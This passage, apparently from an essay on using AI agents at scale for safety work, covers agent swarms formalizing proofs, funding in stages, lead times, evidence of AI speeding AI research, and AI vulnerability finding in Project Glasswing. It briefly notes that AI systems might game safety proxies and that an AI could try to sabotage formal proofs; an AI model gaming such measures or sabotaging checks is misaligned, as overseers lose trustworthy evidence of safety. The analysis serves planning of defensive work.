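The first attempts at Fermat failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of all the statements and shows which are ready to be proved. The model could already do the mathematics, but its agents could not combine their work without a shared record.

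Sharing a set of files can also slow a large team down. Agents that edit the same files interfere with each other, and one change can force a recheck of everything that depends on it. Some projects avoid conflicts by sending every change through a single queue, but the queue then limits how fast changes can be made. Chen and colleagues call it the bottleneck of large swarms. If the queue can accept one change a minute, a thousand agents can deliver at most 60 changes an hour in total.

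Human checking can also become a bottleneck. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues cite an automated audit that judged only about 43 percent of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics. Their remedy is to have people check only the main theorem, the definitions and a few milestones before the agents start. The agents can then add any number of intermediate theorems, because a badly chosen one may waste effort but cannot make the main result wrong. Adding agents therefore doesn't add human work. A safety project that uses thousands of agents needs a similar way to limit human checking, which is harder to find when there is no main theorem.

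Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. Well-defined requests and results are easy to arrange in a formalization, but not in open-ended research, where the plan changes as people learn.

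The best evidence on team size comes from a second attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. They coordinated by claiming tasks and leaving notes in an ordinary database. Each agent needed its own virtual machine. When teams shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk space or processing power.

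The second run was about nine times faster than the first, but the larger team had advantages besides its size. It had a newer model, and it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It also used only a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model writes), so the thousand agents together wrote about three times as many tokens per hour as the original dozens. The ninefold gain therefore combines a roughly threefold increase in the rate of work with a threefold reduction in the amount of work. If "dozens" meant 50, the number of agents rose 20-fold, and each wrote about a seventh as much per hour as before. Some may have been waiting for tasks or for Lean to finish checking. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the amount of AI labor, and compute or tokens would be better.

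Formalization is close to the best case for parallel work. Mathematicians had already found a route to each theorem and finished the slow, serial parts, such as the year Wiles spent repairing a gap in his proof, first alone and later with Richard Taylor. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) includes the blueprint of milestones that Axiom's agents received at the start. The published proof was imperfect. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the record, and the team took a different route for one theorem. But the agents always had a definite statement to prove and could use Lean to check whether they had proved it. Safety tasks that share these two features, such as proving that a program has a certain security property, should divide about as well, but finding out what makes a model deceptive has neither feature.

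### What the finished work adds

Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's 11-day result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He was impressed by what it showed about formalization, but everyone already knew that the theorem was true. Similarly, a thousand agents may do a hundred times as much safety work as ten, but that work may make the world a hundred times safer, slightly safer or no safer.

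The economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted shared goods in 1983 by how individual contributions combine. In the usual case, the good depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. His example of a "weakest link" was a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, so the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. His example of a "best shot" was a ring of missile batteries defending against a single incoming missile, where only one battery needs to hit it. A useful fourth case is a threshold, where contributions achieve nothing until they reach a certain total, as with a bridge that has to reach the other bank.

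Hirshleifer studied when people would contribute to such goods voluntarily. He was not writing about AI, so the table's matches with safety work are inferences.

| Type | What decides the level of protection | When more labor helps | Safety work that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | The total of all contributions | Always | Reading transcripts of agents' work for signs of misbehavior |
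| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Only at the weakest point | Screening DNA orders, if a buyer can turn to the laxest supplier |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Only if it beats the best so far | Finding an alignment method that every company can copy |
| Threshold | Whether the total reaches a set level | Only if the total reaches that level | Explaining enough of a neural network to rule out hidden behavior |

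AI labor best suits tasks where the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, although even there the returns usually fall as people use up the easiest opportunities. Where the result depends on the weakest link, the difficulty is often getting access to that link. If one DNA supplier refuses to screen its orders, a million agents improving the other suppliers' screening software will not solve the problem, and the useful work is to persuade or compel the one that refuses.

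In the best-shot case, each extra attempt helps less than the one before. Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 ideas lies about 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 therefore takes 900 more attempts and adds about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

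These figures assume that someone can tell which idea is best. If judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, the idea they choose out of 1,000 will on average be just 1 standard deviation above the mean. A perfect judge would do about as well with four ideas. Raising the correlation to 0.5 raises the result to 1.6 standard deviations, slightly more than a perfect judge would get from ten ideas. For fuzzy research, better judgment can therefore help more than a vast increase in the number of attempts.

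A threshold makes small experiments misleading. The first 90 percent of the labor may seem to achieve nothing, so a funder might give up just before the work would have produced results. Or a measure of partial progress might rise steadily while safety doesn't improve, as with the neural network explanations that covered half of a behavior when only 99 percent would have mattered. Likewise, the count of proved theorems climbed from the first day, but the Fermat theorem itself stayed unproved until the last piece was proved.

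A task can also change from a best-shot problem to a weakest-link problem. Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, because one success is enough if everyone else can use it. Once the method exists, every company has to adopt it, and this is a weakest-link problem because one careless company could still build a dangerous system. More research labor may find the method, but it does little to get every company to use it.

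### Attackers have AI labor too

In cyber defense and biosecurity, attackers can also use AI, often the same models, which changes what defenders gain from their labor. Suppose a program has 1,000 places where a flaw might be, and 10 of them contain one. An attacker who checks the places in random order will need about 91 tries on average to find a flaw. If defenders repair nine of the ten flaws, the attacker will need about 500, more than five times as many, even though one flaw remains.

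Suppose the attacker also gets ten times as much labor. The 500 tries then take as long as 50 did before, so the program is easier to break into than it was at the start, when the attacker needed 91. The defenders' work was still valuable, because without it the attacker would have needed only as long as nine tries took before. But someone counting repaired flaws would have seen great progress even though the program had become less safe.

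Attackers' growing labor is therefore a reason to put more labor into defense, even though defenders may only keep pace. Their best chance is to search for flaws first. A program has a finite number of flaws, and if defenders fix them all before release, extra labor won't help attackers break that program. In practice, defenders can rarely know that they have found every flaw, and the ones they do find may go unpatched for a long time. In biology, laboratory work slows both sides.

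Alignment research has no outside opponent whose labor grows along with the researchers' own, but the improvements that make AI labor more useful also produce more capable systems to align.

### Paying for scale in stages

Nobody can tell in advance how quickly the returns to a safety task will fall, but a funder can buy a little labor first and measure the returns. In 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, proposed a way to do this. He thinks AI safety funders have been far too cautious, and he wants them to encourage projects that could usefully spend $100 million or more on AI labor. He was speaking for himself, not for Apollo.

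The first grant might be $5 million for a year, of which $3 million pays for compute. Before the work begins, the funder and the researchers agree on what evidence would justify more money. By default, this would be a plot of a proxy measure of safety against spending. One possible proxy is the number of distinct, seriously harmful features that a method finds inside AI models, confirmed by a human expert. If the plot looks good, a second grant of $14 million follows, with $10 million for scaling up the work. The next milestone might be four more points on the plot with little or no sign of diminishing returns. A third grant would provide $108 million, perhaps only a few months after the second. The researchers would have to publish the relevant details, and if the returns were still strong, spending might rise to $1 billion.

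A funder could use such a plot to decide whether to pay for more compute. Suppose a project finds 100 faults with its first $3 million of compute, and the number of faults grows with the square root of total spending. It would find about 183 faults for $10 million and about 577 for $100 million. The average cost per fault would rise from $30,000 at $3 million to about $173,000 at $100 million, but the additional faults found by going from $10 million to $100 million would cost about $228,000 each. A funder considering that increase should use the $228,000 figure and ask whether another project could add more safety for that price.

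The budgets would also leave far less human attention for each dollar of AI labor. Between the first grant and the third, money for staff and overhead rises from $2 million to $8 million, while money for AI labor rises from $3 million to $100 million. That takes AI labor from $1.50 to $12.50 for each dollar of staff and overhead. If the proxy needs an expert to confirm every finding, the experts could run out of time while there was still useful work to do.

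Hobbhahn considers monitoring (watching AI systems at work for signs of misbehavior) one of the clearest candidates for such grants. He argues that researchers can generate millions of examples and score new methods automatically. Apollo is building a product based on this research, so he has both experience and a stake in the field. He also thinks automated red-teaming is easier to scale than evaluations. He would most like to scale up conceptual alignment research, but he expects many grants there to fail early and knows much less about how to scale it.

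One objection is that researchers with $100 million at stake, or the AI systems they use, will find ways to raise the proxy without making anything safer. Hobbhahn agrees that this may well happen. He would look for measures that are harder to game, and if every measure for a program were gamed, he would take that as useful evidence that the program should stop.

The reply holds only if the funder can tell that the measure has failed, which the plot can't show. The line rises whether the project is succeeding or the measure is being gamed. It also rises when repaired faults are counted honestly but one remaining fault is enough for an attacker. The funder would need a second measure that the researchers don't optimize for, such as having an independent team attack the finished system at each stage, and would have to pay for it before knowing whether the first measure had failed.

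## How urgent the work is and how long it takes

Buying AI labor in stages takes time as well as money. Hobbhahn's first grant would run for a year before the funder decided whether to pay for more, and by then it might be too late to start some kinds of protection. How long a task can wait depends on its deadline (the date by which people need the protection) and its lead time (the calendar time it takes no matter how much labor is available). Faster agents can finish a long chain of proofs sooner, but they can't shorten a safety trial that has to run for two years.

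### The latest start date

The latest date on which a task can start and still finish in time is

latest start date = deadline − lead time

This assumes that labor is so plentiful that the rest of the work takes almost no time. If the available agents need two months for that work, the task has to start two months earlier. More labor can eliminate those two months but can't shorten the lead time.

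The table gives three examples with invented figures, counted in months from today.

| Task | Deadline | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a flaw in widely used software | Month 6 | 1 month, while operators test and install it | Month 5 |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Month 24 | 20 months, to build production lines and make the equipment | Month 4 |
| Alignment method | Month 24 | Unknown: 6, 18 or 48 months | Month 18, month 6 or two years ago |

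Work on the stockpile has to start before work on the patch, even though the patch is needed a year and a half earlier. Ranking the tasks by deadline alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

The latest start date for the alignment method depends on how long the method takes. If the three durations are equally likely, starting within the next six months gives a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. Starting between month 6 and month 18 gives a one-third chance, and starting later gives no chance. If the method takes 48 months, even starting today is too late unless the deadline moves later.

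Deadlines are uncertain too. Suppose people might need the stockpile in month 12 or in month 36. It is already too late to complete a full stockpile by month 12, though a partial one might still save lives. To meet the month 36 deadline, the work could start as late as month 16. A nearer deadline therefore makes a task more urgent only until its latest start date has passed. After that, the same money and labor will usually do more good on a shorter task. For this reason, Cotra told 80,000 Hours, people should favor short-term work at crunch time.

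### Urgent work that AI labor cannot hurry

An urgent task should start soon, but urgency doesn't make it well suited to AI labor. Suppose the stockpile also needs two months of planning and paperwork before the 20 months of building and production. AI agents might do the planning in a few days, which would cut the project from 22 months to about 20. This is worthwhile, but it takes very little AI labor, and a thousand more agents would save no more time. The project mostly needs money, factories and people with the authority to sign contracts.

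Cotra advises specializing now in the work that AI will be worst placed to do later. She plans around the prediction that AI will help with defense, but doesn't treat it as guaranteed. Her main example is building up physical supplies such as protective equipment and vaccines, because AI may have little advantage at this even when it is already good at the dangerous things the supplies protect against. Wiblin imagined an AI system that designs the perfect protective device and tells people to make ten billion of them, but can't help with the manufacturing.

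Training AI to do slow work is also hard, because each attempt takes so long to judge. It takes about a year to find out whether an AI system can run a large team through a one-year plan, so AI tends to improve slowly at tasks with long lead times.

Deciding to use AI labor also takes time. Cotra said a grant proposal at Open Philanthropy would start with a junior employee and sometimes pass through four layers of approval. She thought spending a billion dollars on one highly automated line of work might need a different process, but didn't know what it would look like. Large companies are also bad at changing direction suddenly, so she would like them to raise safety's share of AI labor steadily as the models improve, leaving less to change at the end.

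### Getting protection in place first

A small speedup can matter a great deal if it changes which of two abilities arrives first. This is Forethought's main reason for speeding up protective tools.

Suppose a dangerous ability arrives in month 12 and the protection against it in month 14, and each month without protection carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe during the two-month gap is then 36 percent. Getting the protection three months sooner closes the gap and removes that risk. If the protection would otherwise have arrived in month 30, getting it three months sooner would shorten the gap from 18 months to 15 and lower the chance only from 98 percent to 96.

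The result depends on how soon the danger would strike. If the chance of it striking is 1 percent a month, closing the two-month gap removes about 2 percentage points of risk, and shortening the 18-month gap by three months removes about 2.5. Each month gained is then worth about the same, so getting the order right has no special value. The ordering argument is strongest for dangers that somebody would exploit almost as soon as they became possible.

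Forethought expects that a determined effort could bring forward the most obviously profitable tools by only weeks or months, because companies are already racing to build them. Tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine might arrive many months or years sooner. Much of the work can happen before AI is good enough for the task. People can collect training data, build tests that score performance, and persuade the eventual users to adopt the tool, so that it comes into use as soon as AI is ready. Even an improvement that the next model makes obsolete may be worth making if it helps during a few critical months.

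AI labor can also be useless for protection if abilities arrive in the wrong order. Cotra's example is AI that is superb at AI research, or perhaps only at helping later models learn from less data, and good at nothing else. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system could hardly take over the world or invent a weapon. Cotra replied that it might still discover, almost by blind search, a training method that quickly produces a far more general and dangerous system. In that scenario, people would know that they had six months left, but their AI systems couldn't help with anything except AI research.

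She considers a milder version of this a serious concern. AI already helps her friends in machine learning research much more than it helps her with grant decisions and strategy, and she expects it to be weaker the further a task is from research and programming. Much alignment research is close to what AI does well, while negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy are far from it. A company could use its AI researchers to fill these gaps, but that would take some of the time the protective work needs.

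### What can wait for better AI

AI progress is also a reason to put off some work. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon make the search much faster, searching by hand now matters only for the years before that AI arrives. Waiting can also save money. If the cost of running a model keeps falling tenfold each year, AI labor that costs $10 million today might cost $1 million in a year.

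A task can wait for better AI if the lead time that still remains when that AI arrives fits before the deadline. Suppose much better AI arrives in month 12, and a patch and a stockpile are both due in month 24. The patch has a one-month lead time and would be ready in month 13, but the stockpile needs 20 months and would be eight months late. A cautious planner would also allow for better AI arriving late, or for its owner refusing to sell access.

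MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving every problem except alignment to a future aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They accept that some problems, such as the risks of nanotechnology, can mostly wait, though they want a few people to build expertise now. Other problems will arrive before AI can manage them. For example, if a small group used AI to seize control of a country, a later and wiser AI might be unable to undo the damage because the same group would control that AI.

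Some opportunities also close early. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could last for decades, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, even with excellent AI advice. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows which side will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one had won, it would have no reason to share.

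Most of these examples depend on human decisions, so they give people more reason to act early than to use a lot of AI labor now. The exception is work that lets AI help sooner, such as collecting the data for a specialized model.

### How close the deadline is

All of this requires an estimate of the deadline, which depends largely on how soon AI will automate AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. It also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. If these dates are the deadlines, a protection that takes three years to build can no longer be finished by the end of 2028, but work on it could start as late as 2029 and still meet the 2032 deadline.

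AI speeding up AI progress would be a sign that the deadline is close, and the strongest evidence of this comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main figure, based on the company's index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on fuzzy tasks may be slower. Outsiders can't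 fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from extra training compute, which AI researchers don't supply, so to double the overall rate, better algorithms must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, and a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra writes that if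 the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Two objections concern what caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, doubling labor alone makes algorithms improve about 46 percent faster, while doubling both labor and compute doubles the rate. Counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. If so,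 the gain would not compound, and Cotra's extrapolation would fail.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup in AI progress as of August 2026. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both claims could be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need increasing help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

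OpenAI's data point to a much sharper change. The company published figures on how well 13 models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is probably that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from all the delayed research and unused compute at once.

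Even a real sevenfold acceleration in this measure would not mean that AI was becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested another reason why indexes of general capability show no matching break. Models may differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which a test of predicting text would miss.

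The evidence conflicts partly because the companies are measuring different things, and partly because no one can tell from a faster rate alone what caused it. Planners therefore have to allow for deadlines several years apart. Tasks with long lead times should start as though the deadline were near, if they can still be finished in time, because a late start may leave people with no protection, which is worse than wasting some money on an early one. Tasks that AI can finish in weeks can wait for clearer evidence, unless the danger they guard against is already present.

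### Moving resources once research passes a threshold

Governments and companies might also be able to postpone the deadline. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found "pace" vague and proposed a conditional version, in which policymakers would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If research passed a threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to shift compute and staff toward spreading existing AI through the economy, making models safer, or strengthening society's defenses.

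The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would write the guidelines in advance. They would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how companies could move researchers and compute while staying commercially viable. Passing a threshold would lead officials to consider such a move but not require it. IFP does not think today's automation justifies one, and it expects most of the benefit to come from the planning itself. AI might still improve much faster under this pacing than it does today.

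Planning ahead would shorten the time it takes to redirect AI labor, and slowing the riskiest research would give slow protective work more time to finish. But the plan doesn't ensure that the resources go to safety, because it also allows using them to spread existing AI, which customers pay for. In Larsen and Dean's imaginary company, most of the compute taken from capabilities research went to serving customers.

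The thresholds would also be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and a reviewer with unusual access can disagree about this, officials with less information will struggle to judge it. IFP wants companies to publish much more about their automated research, including how they divide their compute, but doesn't want the law to require these disclosures.

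A threshold also has to come early enough for the slowest work that depends on it. If research passed the threshold with six months left, AI agents could still patch a lot of software, but work on a stockpile with a 20-month lead time would have had to start 14 months earlier.

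## Cyber defense

AI agents can produce software patches faster than they can produce almost any other kind of protection, but patches only help once people install them. AI labor is well suited to finding flaws and writing fixes, but much less suited to getting those fixes accepted and installed, and a large backlog has built up at those two stages in 2026.

### From flaw to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner doesn't allow. Removing one takes five stages. Someone finds a possible flaw, confirms that it is real and writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. The maintainers, who look after the program's code, then decide whether to accept the patch. Finally, everyone who uses the program has to install the new version. The ratings below are rough judgments based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

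| Stage | Checkability | Parallelism | What more AI labor adds | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | High: a demonstration works or it doesn't | High: agents can search each program separately | Little while earlier finds await review | High: attackers are searching too |
| Confirm it | High for the failure, lower for its importance | High | A lot: most finds still await review | High: someone else may find it first |
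| Write a patch | Medium: tests miss some faults | High across programs | A fair amount, if it saves maintainers work | High |
| Get it accepted | Low: maintainers have to use judgment | Low within one project | Little, unless maintainers have time | High: the flaw stays open meanwhile |
| Install it everywhere | Medium: side effects are hard to foresee | Medium: each organization has its own schedule | Little without access and permission | Highest: the lead time is longest |

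### Finding and confirming flaws

An agent can demonstrate a flaw with an input that makes the program fail, and agents can search different programs at the same time.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the first three stages in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws the organizers had planted. Together, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. The organizers could score the work automatically by checking that a demonstration triggered the flaw and that the patch fixed it without breaking the program's other functions. The challenge did not require teams to persuade maintainers to accept a patch or to update anyone's computer.

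Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and more than 85 percent in 2026. Easy checking explains part of this improvement, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, also credits the models' extensive knowledge of the field.

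In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside organizations access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and publishes the results of that search on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which showed these counts on November 2.

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
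| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the total, and the sample was not random because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that seem most serious. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code.

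Maintainers apply a stricter standard, since a program can fail exactly as the demonstration shows without the failure being any use to an attacker. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analyzed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were still undecided. So only 24 percent of the reports he had settled described a vulnerability. Curl is a single project, and other people had already searched its code thoroughly, so the rate may be higher elsewhere.

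Judging severity is harder still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Either figure could be wrong, but a maintainer can't use the ratings to decide which reports to read first if nine out of ten are marked high or critical.

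The search for flaws also provides evidence on how much AI agents duplicate each other's work. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report, and in November it marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the count follows that definition, more than a fifth of the entries repeat work that Anthropic's models had already done. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, instead took the rising number of duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Other entries give his worry some support, since the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

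### Getting patches accepted

The ledger became controversial mainly because it lists so few fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, and Poireault cites Garrity's count of another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Since early September, the models had found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, while the ledger had added only 15 fixes.

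Anthropic's dashboard reports 629 patched flaws, more than VulnCheck counted. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to counting methods. The dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review by advertising its products.

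The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 in late August to 629 in early November, a gain of 208 instead of 15. Even so, maintainers were patching about three flaws a day while the models found more than 170 possible new ones. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to clear the reports already waiting. The rate will probably rise, since Anthropic had sent many of the reports only recently, and some reports won't need a patch.

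Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger addresses part of this complaint by giving a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that the published report matches the original. But they can't judge whether a flaw is serious until Anthropic publishes the details.

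Anthropic's explanation is that people can't review the findings quickly enough. It says it has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It also says that patch counts measure impact more reliably than counts of confirmed findings, but lag behind the work. The ledger also omits fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products.

Those fixes are probably a large part of the benefit. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster, and that Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to keep growing for some time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers fixes in Anthropic's own systems. An "issue" may be much less serious than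 a vulnerability, so the 18,000 and the 629 are not directly comparable. But a company that finds a flaw in its own code can order its staff to fix it, while an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers.

Maintainers have to review a patch even when it stops the demonstrated failure and passes the program's tests, because it can still leave the underlying mistake in place. It can also make the code harder to maintain, a problem METR found in agents' ordinary programming work too.

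In October, Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a service that sends its models' reports directly to projects that sign up, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This avoids the queue at Anthropic, but maintainers must check the reports themselves. VulnCheck links the disappointing reports curl received to the service. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since October 26 because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

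Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for security reports and needs two hours for each. If 24 percent of the reports describe real vulnerabilities, as in curl's settled cases, the maintainer will find about one a week. If 94 percent do, the maintainer will find nearly five. More AI labor on finding flaws would not change either number, but more labor on checking reports before sending them could move a project from one a week toward five.

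Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks each finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them, compared with about 12 percent of Anthropic's reports. He is describing his own work, and an average of eight reports per project is much easier to handle than a large number. Still, his result suggests that maintainers will act on reports that don't waste their time. Anthropic has adopted some of the same methods. It includes a patch where it can, and it agrees on a pace with the maintainers before sending one project many reports.

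### Getting patches installed

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the credit-rating agency Moody's found in October 2026 that vulnerabilities under active attack typically take three months to patch. Many organizations first test a new version with their other software, and a hospital or power company can't shut down its systems whenever a patch appears. AI agents could do much of the testing, but only if the organization gives them access. Installation is also close to a weakest-link problem, since one unpatched computer may let an attacker into a network.

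AI has made these delays more dangerous. Security researchers usually tell maintainers about a flaw privately and give them a fixed period to repair it before publishing the details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens Anthropic's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, and to 45 days for others. Anthropic reasons that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it won't stay secret for months. Models can also help write the fix. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that can't be fixed so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

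Anthropic will also share the full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. An organization that takes 90 days to install the patch would be exposed for 60 days after the details became public, up from 45. Waiting longer would help that organization only if attackers didn't find the flaw on their own in the meantime. A shorter period therefore makes sense if it gets people to install patches faster, but AI labor can't speed up installation by finding more flaws.

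Defenders can at least choose which patches to install first. According to VulnCheck, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities gained 93,450 entries between January and early November 2026, and few organizations could treat them all as equally urgent.

If attackers exploit 1 percent of all flaws, someone who patches flaws in random order will fix about 100 for each one that attackers use. If an AI system could identify a group containing a tenth of all flaws but half of the exploited ones, someone who patched that group first would fix only about 20 for each exploited flaw. People could check the system's predictions, but only after some months. The predictions could also become outdated as attackers got more AI labor and began to use flaws that had not been worth their time before.

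Attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck argues from this low rate that Glasswing's findings are not very dangerous. But the rate would also be low if defenders had found and fixed dangerous flaws first, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Proving that a program has no such flaws

An agent may find many flaws in a program and still miss some. Formal verification is the strongest form of checking because it can rule out a whole class of flaws with a mathematical proof about the program. People or AI systems describe how the computer executes instructions, state the property the program should have, and write a proof that the program has it. A second program, the proof checker, then checks every step of the proof.

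A sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs, even those written by an AI system trying to sabotage the work. Such a system could still prove a weaker property than people wanted.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the small core program that controls what other software can do, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases patched them before completing the proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*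 (2026).

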